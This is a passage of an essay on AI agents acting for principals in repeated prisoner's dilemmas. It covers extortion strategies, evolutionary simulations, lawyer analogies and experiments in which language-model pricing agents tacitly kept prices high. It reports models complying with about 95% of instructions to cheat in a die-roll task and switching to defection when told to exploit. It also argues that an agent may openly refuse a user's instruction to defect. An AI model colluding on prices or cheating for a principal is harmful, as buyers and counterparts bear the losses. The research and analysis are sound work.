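| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

The extortioner still wins every match, but each increase in its demands lowers its own score, although the same increase would raise its score against a counterpart that always cooperates.

Tit for tat also denies the extortioner any profit, but every factor above 1 earns the extortioner the same long-run average of 1, so a program that changes its factor in small steps gains nothing by becoming slightly fairer. ZDGTFT-2 rewards each step toward fairness, and its own principal earns more than the 1 that tit for tat would get.

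An unbending strategy doesn't have to be generous. The PSO Gambler, which machine learning produced for these payoffs, cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12. It never cooperates right after exploiting a cooperator, and it holds the factor-3 extortioner to an average of about 1.91. Win-stay lose-shift is not unbending with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the extortioner's average against it rises with the factor, from 2 towards 2.67. It becomes unbending when T + S is less than 2P, meaning that one-sided cooperation gives the pair a lower total than mutual defection. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, for instance, win-stay lose-shift even outscores the extortioner.

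This works only if the extortioner adapts. An extortioner with a fixed strategy will keep taking 2.20 from ZDGTFT-2. If both sides adapt, the result depends on their relative speeds. In the extreme cases, where only one side adapts, a fixed unbending player makes its counterpart play fair and a fixed extortioner makes its counterpart submit. Chen and Fu found that unbending players could still enforce fairness while adapting quickly, provided they stayed partly unbending. This gives developers a reason not to let an agent freely adjust its disposition to whatever recently earned the most, since an extortionate counterpart could train it.

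### Populations that copy success

Extortion earns less as more agents copy it. Suppose everyone in a large population cooperates unconditionally and earns 3, and then one agent switches to factor-3 extortion and earns 3.73. As others copy it, extortioners meet each other more often, and they earn only 1 each when they do. The two strategies earn equal amounts when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population. Everyone then averages about 2.52, so the extortioners earn less than they did before anyone extorted.

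Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if newcomers can't spread once everyone uses it. A newcomer spreads if it does better against the residents than they do against each other. Extortioners get an average payoff of 1 against each other, but their rule gives more than 1 to any counterpart that gets them to cooperate some of the time. Adami and Hintze conclude that extortion is evolutionarily unstable for any finite extortion factor.

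Adami and Hintze found a similar weakness in an equaliser that fixes every counterpart's average payoff at 2. It beats win-stay lose-shift by 2.45 to 2. But players of win-stay lose-shift earn 3 with each other, and they drove the equaliser to extinction from every starting mixture tested. In other simulations, Adami and Hintze let the strategies mutate, starting with 1,024 copies of the equaliser. The population evolved away from it, partly because a small change to its four probabilities usually destroys the exact relation between them that fixes the counterpart's payoff.

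Extortion can still help cooperation to begin. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma games*, simulated populations in which players copied others who earned more and occasionally tried another strategy. With only constant defection and win-stay lose-shift available, defection prevailed at every population size. When they added extortion, win-stay lose-shift took over in large populations. The usual payoffs allow a similar route to generous tit for tat that forgives one defection in three:

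| Residents | Newcomer | Residents' average with each other | Newcomer's average with residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Generous tit for tat | 1 | 0.67 |
| Always defect | Extortionate | 1 | 1 |
| Extortionate | Generous tit for tat | 1 | 1.54 |
| Generous tit for tat | Extortionate | 3 | 2.62 |
| Generous tit for tat | Always defect | 3 | 2.33 |

In a population of defectors, generous tit for tat does worse than the defectors, so it can't easily get started. Extortioners do no worse than defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once extortioners are common, generous newcomers do better and replace them, and afterwards players gain nothing by switching to extortion or defection. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, tit for tat worked slightly better than extortion as the intermediate step, so a developer who wants to encourage cooperation among defectors doesn't need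 to deploy an extortioner.

Extortion can do better in very small populations than in large ones because no player meets itself. Hilbe and colleagues give an example with an extortion factor of 100, in a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. In a huge population that is 40% win-stay lose-shift and 60% extortion, win-stay lose-shift earns 0.81 on average and extortion earns 0.45. In a population of five, with two win-stay lose-shift players and three extortioners, extortion earns 0.57 and win-stay lose-shift earns 0.51. Each extortioner meets two win-stay lose-shift players and only two other extortioners, so beating the other side matters more. With their settings, this advantage disappeared in populations of more than about ten.

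Generosity does best in large populations, provided it has limits. Stewart and Plotkin worked out when a population of generous zero-determinant players can resist every possible newcomer. They assumed that payoffs have only a weak influence on who copies whom. Let m be the newcomer's average against a resident and r the resident's average against the newcomer. Residents earn 3 with each other, and newcomers can earn at most 3 with each other. In a large population, the residents are safe if

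3 + 2m ≤ r + 6, which is the same as 3 − r ≤ 2(3 − m).

The resident's shortfall from mutual cooperation must therefore be at most twice the newcomer's, so the largest safe factor is 2. In a population of 100, it is 1.97. ZDGTFT-2 is right at this limit, while the strongly generous program in the experiment with students exceeds it with a factor of 3.

Stewart and Plotkin also let populations explore all memory-one strategies, with ten million mutants taking over in each simulation. Except when very small, the populations spent over 100 times as long near the safe generous strategies as chance would predict. This is strong evidence about strategies that vary randomly and spread by copying, but developers don't pick four probabilities at random, and they can rarely see what a rival's agent earns. Cooperation also may not last. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion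 and Compliance*, found cycles in which extortion helped a selfish population become generous, and other strategies later undermined the generosity.

In most of these models, any player can meet any other. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) instead had players interact only with neighbours, as firms in a supply chain might, and found that extortion helped cooperation get into the population. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) adds the PSO Gambler to this kind of setting. The Gambler's share of the population stayed almost constant as the extortioners became greedier, and its presence made cooperation much more resilient.

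### Partners and rivals

Theorists later sorted many of these strategies into two classes, rivals and partners. By Pal and colleagues' definitions, a rival never earns less than its counterpart, whoever that is. A partner cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no counterpart can earn more against it than that copy does. Constant defection and extortion are rivals. Grim, generous tit for tat with a forgiveness rate under 1/3, and ZDGTFT-2 are partners if the game is long enough. Unconditional cooperation is neither, since a defector can earn 5 against it every round.

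In an endless game, tit for tat is both a partner and a rival, because it sustains cooperation with itself and keeps the two players' average payoffs equal. If the game may end, no strategy can be both. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, which leaves it behind if its counterpart defects and the game then stops. A rival can never risk being the first to cooperate, so two rivals defect against each other in every round.

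The evolutionary results fit this division. Large populations and long relationships favour partners, while small populations and short relationships favour rivals. But a principal deciding how its agent should behave also needs to know what the agent's counterparts will do, because a rival earns more than a partner when most counterparts cooperate unconditionally.

### A model that meets itself

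A firm that builds an agent for its own dock is choosing how one player behaves. A developer whose model acts for millions of principals is choosing how part of the population behaves, and it has to count how the model fares against itself. This argument for a partner disposition has four premises:

- The model often deals with copies of itself.
- It treats a copy as it would treat a stranger.
- The copies share a disposition that individual principals don't replace.
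- The developer cares what the principals on both sides earn.

If all four hold, a copy is as bad a counterpart for an extortionate agent as a tit-for-tat player, because two extortionate copies earn only 1 each. The 73% threshold then applies to all the agent's encounters, including those with copies. If copies make up more than 4/15 (about 27%) of its encounters, extortion earns less than reciprocity even if every other counterpart cooperates unconditionally. For constant defection, the limit is one half. Errors strengthen the case for forgiveness, because strict tit for tat does badly against itself after a mistaken move.

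**Meeting copies.** A model with a large market share may not often meet copies of itself. If one developer's model serves most buyers and another's serves most sellers, each model mainly meets the other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied two such populations, hosts and the microbes that live in them. When both adapted at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the microbes adapted 200 times faster, the hosts evolved extortion and gained over ten times as much from the relationship as the microbes did, because the microbes adjusted to them.

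A buyers' model that changes only with each release would be in the hosts' position if it faced sellers' software that adjusts its behaviour every night. Extortion could last there, and self-play would be no argument against it. The case for a partner disposition is much stronger for a general assistant that people use on both sides of the same dealings.

**Recognising copies.** An agent that could recognise its copies might cooperate with them and exploit everyone else. Adami and Hintze gave their equaliser a tag for this purpose. It could then drive out constant defectors once it made up more than 20% of the population. But when the defectors could also recognise one another and cooperate among themselves, the equaliser needed to make up over 69%. Other agents could imitate the tag to get the cooperation meant for copies.

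Strategies can learn to recognise copies of themselves without being designed to. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained strategies to survive in evolving populations. Those that resisted invasion best used handshakes, opening sequences of moves that let copies identify each other. The strategies best at invading other populations had been trained to maximise total payoff. A developer therefore can't assume that its model treats copies of itself like strangers, and should test whether it does.

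Principals can change how a model behaves, sometimes with a single sentence. Pal and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and 2025. Four switched to constant defection when told to try to get more points than the other agent, and all five did when told to exploit it as much as possible. The developer's choice of disposition is therefore only a default, and it will last only if principals have little reason to override it.

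Principals have little reason to tell their agents to defect against a partner strategy, because no counterpart can earn more against it than by cooperating. If the shared model cooperated unconditionally, any principal could gain 2 points a round by telling its own agent to defect. Without competitive instructions, all five models played strategies that are partner strategies in an endless game. When the game had a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only two of these strategies were still equilibria. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, always returned to cooperation after mutual defection, so a constant defector could exploit it every other round, as it could win-stay lose-shift. In a game that may end, the defector would earn slightly more this way than by cooperating.

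A change of strategy can benefit one principal but hurt principals as a group, even when the strategy their agents share is a partner strategy. Suppose half of an agent's counterparts are copies of the same model, which forgives one defection in three, and the other half are unconditional cooperators from other developers. If one agent alone switches to factor-3 extortion, its principal averages 3.17 instead of 3. If every copy switches, each principal averages 2.36. A developer that counts all its principals would therefore refuse the change, even though any one principal would gain if only their agent switched.

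## What loyalty to the principal requires

A developer that refuses to let one principal's agent extort, for the sake of its other principals, seems to be building a disloyal agent. The furniture maker never agreed to look after anyone else's interests. A case for extortion based on loyalty needs three premises:

- An agent should get its principal as much as it can.
- Extortion gets more than cooperation does from counterparts that yield.
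- Nothing except the principal's interest binds the agent.

If all three are true, the agent should extort any counterpart that is likely to yield.

Most people would agree that an agent should get its principal as much as it can, but that has to include the effects on the principal's other dealings. If the printer yields completely, factor-3 extortion earns the furniture maker about 36 points more than mutual cooperation would over an expected 50 weeks. The padded requests carry the furniture maker's name, so the firm gets the bad reputation and will still have it after the software is gone. If a timber supplier with a similar relationship to the firm hears about the requests and stops cooperating, mutual defection would leave the furniture maker 100 points worse off over the same period. A 36% chance of losing that one relationship would cancel the gain from extortion.

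Extortion does get more from counterparts that yield, but the agent has to identify them in advance. If the others play tit for tat, the agent should use extortion only when it is more than 73% sure that its counterpart will yield, the same threshold as before.

Human agents have duties besides loyalty to their principals. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to the other side, however much the client would gain. Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts, and the rule doesn't normally cover what they say about the price a client would accept. The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation* goes further and argues that candour between opposing lawyers is compatible with zealous advocacy, because lawyers can cooperate without giving in to the other side.

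If a booking request at the dock states how many hours the firm needs, a padded request is a lie, so a truthfulness rule would prevent an agent from defecting this way. The agent could still extort by other means, such as releasing unused hours too late for the printer to use them. The furniture maker may not want that, though. Many people would not treat a neighbour this way in person, and a loyal agent should respect such reluctance.

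The loyalty argument therefore supports extortion only if the counterpart is very likely to give in, others are unlikely to hear about it, the agent doesn't have to lie, and the principal would approve.

### When every agent is loyal

Agents that are loyal to their principals can still face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) work out how much this can hurt the principals in games where each principal delegates its decisions to one agent. They distinguish control, which is how well each agent serves its own principal, from cooperation, which is how well the agents work together. Each depends on alignment (whether preferences match) and capability (how well the agents can act on those preferences).

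Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost everything at stake even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays perfectly. For example, in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4.99, 0.01 and 0, each agent gains only 0.01 by defecting, yet both defect and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 4.99.

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best available. The limit has separate terms for disloyalty, for agents' mistakes and for failures of cooperation, and a correction for agents that measure payoffs on different scales. If the agents are loyal, make no mistakes and use their principals' scale, only the cooperation term remains:

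shortfall ≤ (1 − c)(w* − w₀).

Here w* is the best possible average payoff, w₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium, and c is the share of the gap between them that the agents can close by cooperating. In a single week at the dock, w* is 3 and w₀ is 1. If two loyal agents have no way to cooperate (c = 0), each principal can therefore get 2 points less than the best possible average. Commitments, communication and shared norms can all raise c.

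Full cooperation between loyal agents can still produce an unfair result. Suppose the furniture maker's agent counts every payoff double. Doubling doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers, so its preferences still match the furniture maker's. But if the two agents maximise their combined score, they will let the furniture maker pad every week, since 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3. The printer gets nothing, and the principals' actual total falls from 6 to 5. Sourbut and colleagues prove that loyal, fully cooperative agents reach an outcome where no principal can do better without another doing worse, but that this outcome maximises the principals' total only if the agents' scales match.

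### Committing through an agent

An agent can also change what the other side does. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described two ways a principal can use an agent to strengthen a commitment. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or it can bring in an agent with interests of its own. Schelling's example of the second is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for choosing an agent for its effect on others.

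Suppose each firm at the dock chooses a fixed disposition for its agent. The table shows the long-run averages, with the furniture maker's first.

| Furniture maker's agent | Printer's agent always cooperates | Printer's agent plays tit for tat | Printer's agent extorts (factor 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| Plays tit for tat | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Extorts (factor 3) | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

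If the furniture maker visibly commits to extortion first, the printer's best choice is an agent that always cooperates. This is the strongest version of the loyalty argument, since the extorting agent makes its counterpart yield instead of hoping to find one that does. But the printer can commit too. If both firms choose extortion, each gets 1. If the printer has already committed to tit for tat, the furniture maker gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by extorting. A principal can therefore benefit from an agent that won't give in, even though giving in would earn more once the other side has committed to extortion.

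Commitment can also make cooperation possible between people who will never meet again. *Disputing Through Agents*, by Gilson and Mnookin, applies this idea to lawyers, using the example of a lawsuit over $100 in which each side can disclose all its evidence or hide the unfavourable part. If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide evidence, each gets $35 after paying to extract some of what the other has hidden. If only one hides evidence, that side gets $70 and the other $15. The clients are unlikely to sue each other again, so both have reason to hide evidence. But their lawyers will have other cases, and a reputation for cooperating can bring them clients and higher fees.

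Gilson and Mnookin assume that each client names a lawyer before the case starts, and that a client who has chosen a cooperative lawyer can switch at no cost if the other side has hired a "gladiator". Choosing a cooperative lawyer is then safe, because the client gets $50 if the other side does the same, and otherwise switches and gets $35. Defecting once the case is under way is expensive, because the client would have to pay a new lawyer to learn the case from scratch.

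*Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997) reports an experiment in which 86 Harvard law students each chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They could choose one of three agents: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, or one that followed a mixture of moves the student had fixed in advance. The cooperative agent was picked by 17.5% of students when they had to keep their first choice, and by 76.1% when those who picked it could switch after seeing an uncooperative opponent.

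The share of cooperative moves rose from 39% to 80%, but the 80% counts the students' first choices. Nine students with cooperative agents met uncooperative ones, and all nine switched. In the final matches, about 64% of moves were cooperative, and 13 of the 23 pairs cooperated throughout. Because the experimenters guaranteed that the cooperative agent would cooperate, the result supports the part of the theory about choosing agents but doesn't test whether reputation keeps a real agent cooperative.

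A reputation for cooperation depends on the other side noticing defections. Gilson and Mnookin point out that an opposing lawyer can often recognise uncooperative behaviour that nobody could prove in court, and that this recognition is enough to damage a reputation. They warn that two lawyers might collude to prolong a case and collect more fees, or that a lawyer might give in to pressure for tougher tactics from a client who provides most of the firm's income. A developer that charges by usage could likewise profit from long negotiations, and one that depends on a few large business customers could face similar pressure to make its agents tougher.

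A principal can also replace a cooperative AI agent midway more easily than a cooperative lawyer, because a new model can read the whole file in seconds. A counterpart can therefore infer less about what the principal will do from a developer's reputation than from a lawyer's, unless something stops the principal from changing agents.

### One dealing for the user, many for the model

Suppose a user will deal with a counterpart only once, through an agent, with the usual payoffs. The counterpart cooperates because the model the agent runs on has a good reputation. By defecting, the agent would earn its user 5 instead of 3.

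Other users of the model will lose points because of that gain. If the counterpart, or someone it warns, later defects against another user's agent, and that agent expects this and also defects, its user gets 1 point instead of 3. One such loss cancels the first user's gain of 2 points, and each further one leaves the model's users worse off overall. The betrayed counterpart has also lost 3 points.

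If counterparts can't tell which model they are facing, a betrayal makes them distrust every developer's agents. If a model has a share s of the market and one betrayal spoils k later dealings, the model's users lose 2ks points on average. Refusing to defect therefore benefits them as a group only if k is greater than 1/s. For a model with a fifth of the market, k would have to be more than five. A small developer therefore has little to gain from restraint unless counterparts can identify its agents.

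Gilson and Mnookin describe the same conflict between a client, who sees a single round, and a lawyer, who plays many rounds for different clients. Two cooperative lawyers are exchanging documents informally, and one client tells its lawyer to hold back an important one. Gilson and Mnookin consider what the lawyer can do if this would be legal:

- **Refuse.** This protects the lawyer's reputation, but professional rules give the client a strong claim to decide on strategy.
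- **Warn the other side.** One lawyer simply said "en garde" to opposing counsel. This arguably breaches the client's confidence, and it also undermines the strategy the client has chosen.
- **Withdraw.** Gilson and Mnookin consider this the best response, but the rules they examined restricted it, and it was unclear whether they allowed it in such a case.

One proposal is for the client to agree to a cooperative approach when hiring the lawyer, and to give the lawyer an unrestricted right to withdraw if they later disagree about strategy. Its proponents argue that this expands the client's control, since a client who can't make a binding commitment can't get the benefits of one.

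The same solution works for an AI agent. It may refuse to defect for the extra 2 points if the user knew about this limit when choosing the agent and could have chosen another. The user has also benefited from the limit, since the counterpart cooperated only because other users' agents had cooperated with their counterparts. The agent should refuse openly and leave the user free to act in person, under their own name. Secretly cooperating after the user has told it to defect would be disloyal, because the user would be relying on it to follow the instruction.

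A user's consent to a limit means less if every available agent has the same limit, or if the limit appears only in terms that nobody reads. The developer then needs a justification that doesn't depend on the user's agreement, such as preventing harm to the counterpart.

A lawyer who retaliates against the other side's defection may look like the one who defected first. Gilson and Mnookin therefore suggest that the cooperative lawyer bring in a "gladiator", an aggressive litigator, from another firm. At the dock, the shared booking log shows which agent padded its bookings first, so a reciprocal agent can retaliate without damaging its model's reputation.

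### Who may authorise generosity

The opposite worry is that a generous agent gives away its principal's money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of agent properties describes altruism as benefiting others at a material cost to the agent. A delegated agent has nothing of its own to give, so its principal bears the cost.

Some generosity benefits the principal. Suppose the printer's agent plays tit for tat and pads one request by mistake. If the furniture maker's agent forgives it, honest booking resumes and the furniture maker earns 30 points over the next ten weeks. If it retaliates, the two agents take turns defecting and the furniture maker earns 25. Forgiving earns 2 points less than retaliating in the first week, but its total is higher by the end of the second.

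If the mistake happens just before the printer's last week at the dock, the furniture maker still loses 2 points by forgiving it, but no later cooperation makes up for the loss. Forgiveness is then a gift to the printer, as it is when an agent keeps forgiving a counterpart that always defects.

Under the Model Rules that Gilson and Mnookin discuss, clients decide on the objectives of a case, and lawyers consult them about the means. This distinction offers a way to decide what authority an agent needs for each kind of generosity. Forgiveness that should benefit the furniture maker later is a means of running the dock well, so a general instruction to handle the bookings covers it. A gift serves a different objective, so the agent needs the furniture maker's permission. The furniture maker might gladly agree, for example if the printer is having a hard year.

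Gilson and Mnookin observe that a choice of means can affect the result so much that it amounts to a choice of objective. Forgiveness is also risky, because the agent may not know whether it is dealing with an accident or a determined defector. Forgiving should be consistent with loyalty if it has a positive expected return when the agent chooses it and the possible loss is capped. For instance, the rule of overlooking at most three padded requests in 50 weeks risks no more than 9 points. The agent should ask the user before exceeding the cap.

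Real instructions may be too vague to settle such cases. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* describes Project Deal, a trial in which agents traded goods for Anthropic employees. The agents worked from a general mandate based on a brief interview, without needing approval for each transaction. One bought its principal a snowboard the person already owned. If such an agent gave a discount to a buyer who was short of money, it would be hard to tell whether this was a sales tactic or an unauthorised gift.

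An agent also shouldn't assume that gifts will earn goodwill for its principal. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that language-model agents that acted fairly overcame people's reluctance to cooperate with machines, but those that acted altruistically or selfishly did not.

### What people ask of their delegates

If loyalty means doing what the principal would want, what people choose when they delegate matters. In several experiments, they chose to cooperate more. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* found that people programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves, because programming made short-term selfish rewards less salient. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) gives the number of volunteers as 1,225.

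Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. Over ten rounds, the group had to pay 120 units into a common account, or everyone would face a 90% chance of losing what they had left. Eight of 12 groups succeeded when people played directly, compared with 13 of 15 when they picked a ready-made agent and 7 of 8 when they programmed their own, though these samples are small. About 41% of the people who programmed an agent made it contribute when the others paid too little, and only 10% made it reciprocal. Making up a shortfall may be self-interested rather than generous here, since it can save the contributor's own money.

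A larger experiment was less favourable to delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 115 groups of four with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk. People who delegated contributed more often. But with five contribution levels to choose from, delegating groups reached the target less often than groups that played directly, 91% of which succeeded. With three levels, delegating groups contributed an average of 92 units in their first game, and anything above 80 was wasted. They averaged 80 in a second game, after they had seen the result and could reprogram their agents. Delegation also made payoffs within groups more unequal, which *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests could discourage people from using it.

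People can also use delegation to get things done that they wouldn't do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported die rolls for money, with higher numbers paying more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, 50% when they chose its training data, and 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest, so the other 85% includes people who moved the dial only slightly.

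These results don't necessarily conflict. In the group experiments, people had to plan for an outcome that everyone shared, while in the die-roll task cheating paid more. The dial also let people profit from cheating without having to state it explicitly.

Köbis and colleagues found that human delegates carried out only about 25–40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, all now superseded, complied with about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in a tax task. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on the specific behaviour to the end of the user's instructions.

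An agent shouldn't treat "get me the best deal you can" as permission to extort. When people had to write their instructions in plain language, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, according to the people who wrote them. A developer that allows extortion could require the user to ask for it explicitly, for example by writing that the agent should keep three quarters of the gains and defect until the other side accepts.

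## When cooperation between agents harms third parties

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma cover only the two principals. An agent can be loyal, honest and cooperative towards its counterpart and still do harm, because the gain from cooperating may come from someone else's loss.

### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them 4 to supply. Every week 100 buyers want one lamp each and value it at 10. Each shop has an agent that sets the week's price at either 8 or 7. Buyers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal.

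If both shops charge 8, each sells 50 lamps and earns 50 × 4 = 200. If both charge 7, each earns 50 × 3 = 150. If only one charges 7, it sells all 100 lamps and earns 300.

| | Other shop charges 8 | Other shop charges 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges 8 | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| Shop charges 7 | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 300, R = 200, P = 150 and S = 0. Charging 8 is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Two tit-for-tat agents can hold the price at 8 if the continuation probability is at least 2/3, a condition that shops competing every week easily meet.

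Cooperation raises the shops' joint profit from 300 to 400. The buyers' total gain, which is the value of the lamps to them minus what they pay, falls from 300 to 200, so the shops gain exactly what the buyers lose. If ten of the buyers valued a lamp at only 7.50, they would stop buying at 8, so the shops would gain 60 and the buyers would lose 95.

Forgiveness makes things worse for buyers. If each price has a 1% chance of going wrong, buyers pay 8 in 25% of weeks when both agents play strict tit for tat, but in about 94% of weeks when both forgive one defection in three. Even an extortionate agent is better for buyers than a fully cooperative one, because with an extortion factor of 3 it undercuts a rival that always charges 8 in one week out of seven.

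### Pricing programs that kept prices high

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that programs can learn to do this on their own. Two programs competed in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. Each used Q-learning, estimating how much each price would earn in the long run, given the last period's prices, and revising the estimates by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and hadn't been told to cooperate, but they ended up with 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have earned compared with competing sellers.

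To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to the old price, mostly within five to seven periods. The undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory, or gave no weight to future profit, they priced close to the competitive level, so the high prices seemed to depend on retaliation. The programs had in effect learned to be reciprocal and forgiving. Grim never appeared, because the programs experimented at random and a single experiment would have led to a long punishment for both.

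In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents competed in the same market. Each agent set a price in each of 300 periods, saw up to 100 periods of history, and wrote plans and insights for its next turn. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. One version of the instructions included a warning to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and another included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to a monopolist's.

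The agents raised or lowered their prices after their rival did, and the response faded over several periods. With the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. With the second, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised the next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The prospect of retaliation therefore explains part of the high prices, though the agents retaliated only mildly.

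*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied a market with four sellers, run by the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. The table compares average prices late in the runs with the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Each product costs 1 to supply.

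| Sellers' agents | Competitive price | Average price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4, reminded that low prices sell more | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.92 |
| Two GPT-5.2, told to protect profitability | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.33 | 1.91 | 2.05 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.33 | 2.29 | 2.05 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.33 | 1.51 | 2.05 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 1.33 | 2.62 | 2.05 |
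| One of each of these four small models | 1.33 | 1.41 | 2.05 |

The GPT-5 nano agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers left, and the sellers earned less on average than they would have by competing. High prices can therefore harm buyers without benefiting sellers.

Lee's agents relied much less on punishment than the Q-learning programs did. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. Later, Gemini agents did so only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. Their prices stayed high mostly because they rarely reacted anymore, so a developer can't protect buyers just by removing an agent's tendency to retaliate.

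### How far the experiments apply to real markets

The oldest objection is that Q-learning is too slow. With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or over 2,300 years at one price a day. Critics also argued that competitors could exploit such programs while the programs were still learning. This objection mostly does not apply to language models, because they are already trained when they are deployed. In Lee's all-Claude markets, the agents settled on a price within 10 to 15 periods.

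Another objection is that high prices may come from poor learning instead of collusion. Calvano and colleagues answered this for their own programs by showing that undercutting was unprofitable. The objection is stronger against Lee's agents, which seldom punished other agents and sometimes got stuck at absurd prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reply that high prices harm consumers whatever their cause. They are right about the harm, but the remedy still depends on the cause. If the cause is poor learning, a more capable agent might correct the mistake.

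Keppo and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, that real sellers differ. They had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 compete in a repeated pricing game and varied one feature at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and an adaptive Q-learning program | 8% |
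| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, and a fifth seller nearly ended it. But a difference in model size barely mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Lee also found that markets with a mix of models were not significantly less collusive on average than markets with a single model, so variety alone does not reliably protect buyers. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92% of the possible collusive profit, more than either model did alone, while the market with one of each model captured almost none. A buyer's protection may depend on which models the sellers use.

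Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Models respond strongly to wording, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that they may recognise a classic game or a test and behave differently elsewhere. But Fish and colleagues found similar results with random changes in demand, sellers of unequal quality and agents with different prompts. In February 2026 they tested GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, which makes it less likely that the effect was only a weakness of older models, though newer models have since replaced that one too.

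The best evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee. Margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted ordinary pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with tacit collusion, although it doesn't show what language models would do. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. The risk to buyers looks real where a few sellers compete repeatedly, and small where there are many.

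### Collusion without an agreement

Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, so it generally doesn't cover two shops that keep prices high just by watching each other.

In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad, then the Justice Department official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, explained how far US prosecutors think existing law goes. According to DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), their position is that a company may not knowingly do with an algorithm what it could not do by a simple agreement. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* notes that prosecutors must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that competitors agreed. According to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, Glad thinks criminal charges are possible when competitors use the same pricing tool, understand that their confidential data will help set one another's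 prices, and take part on that understanding.

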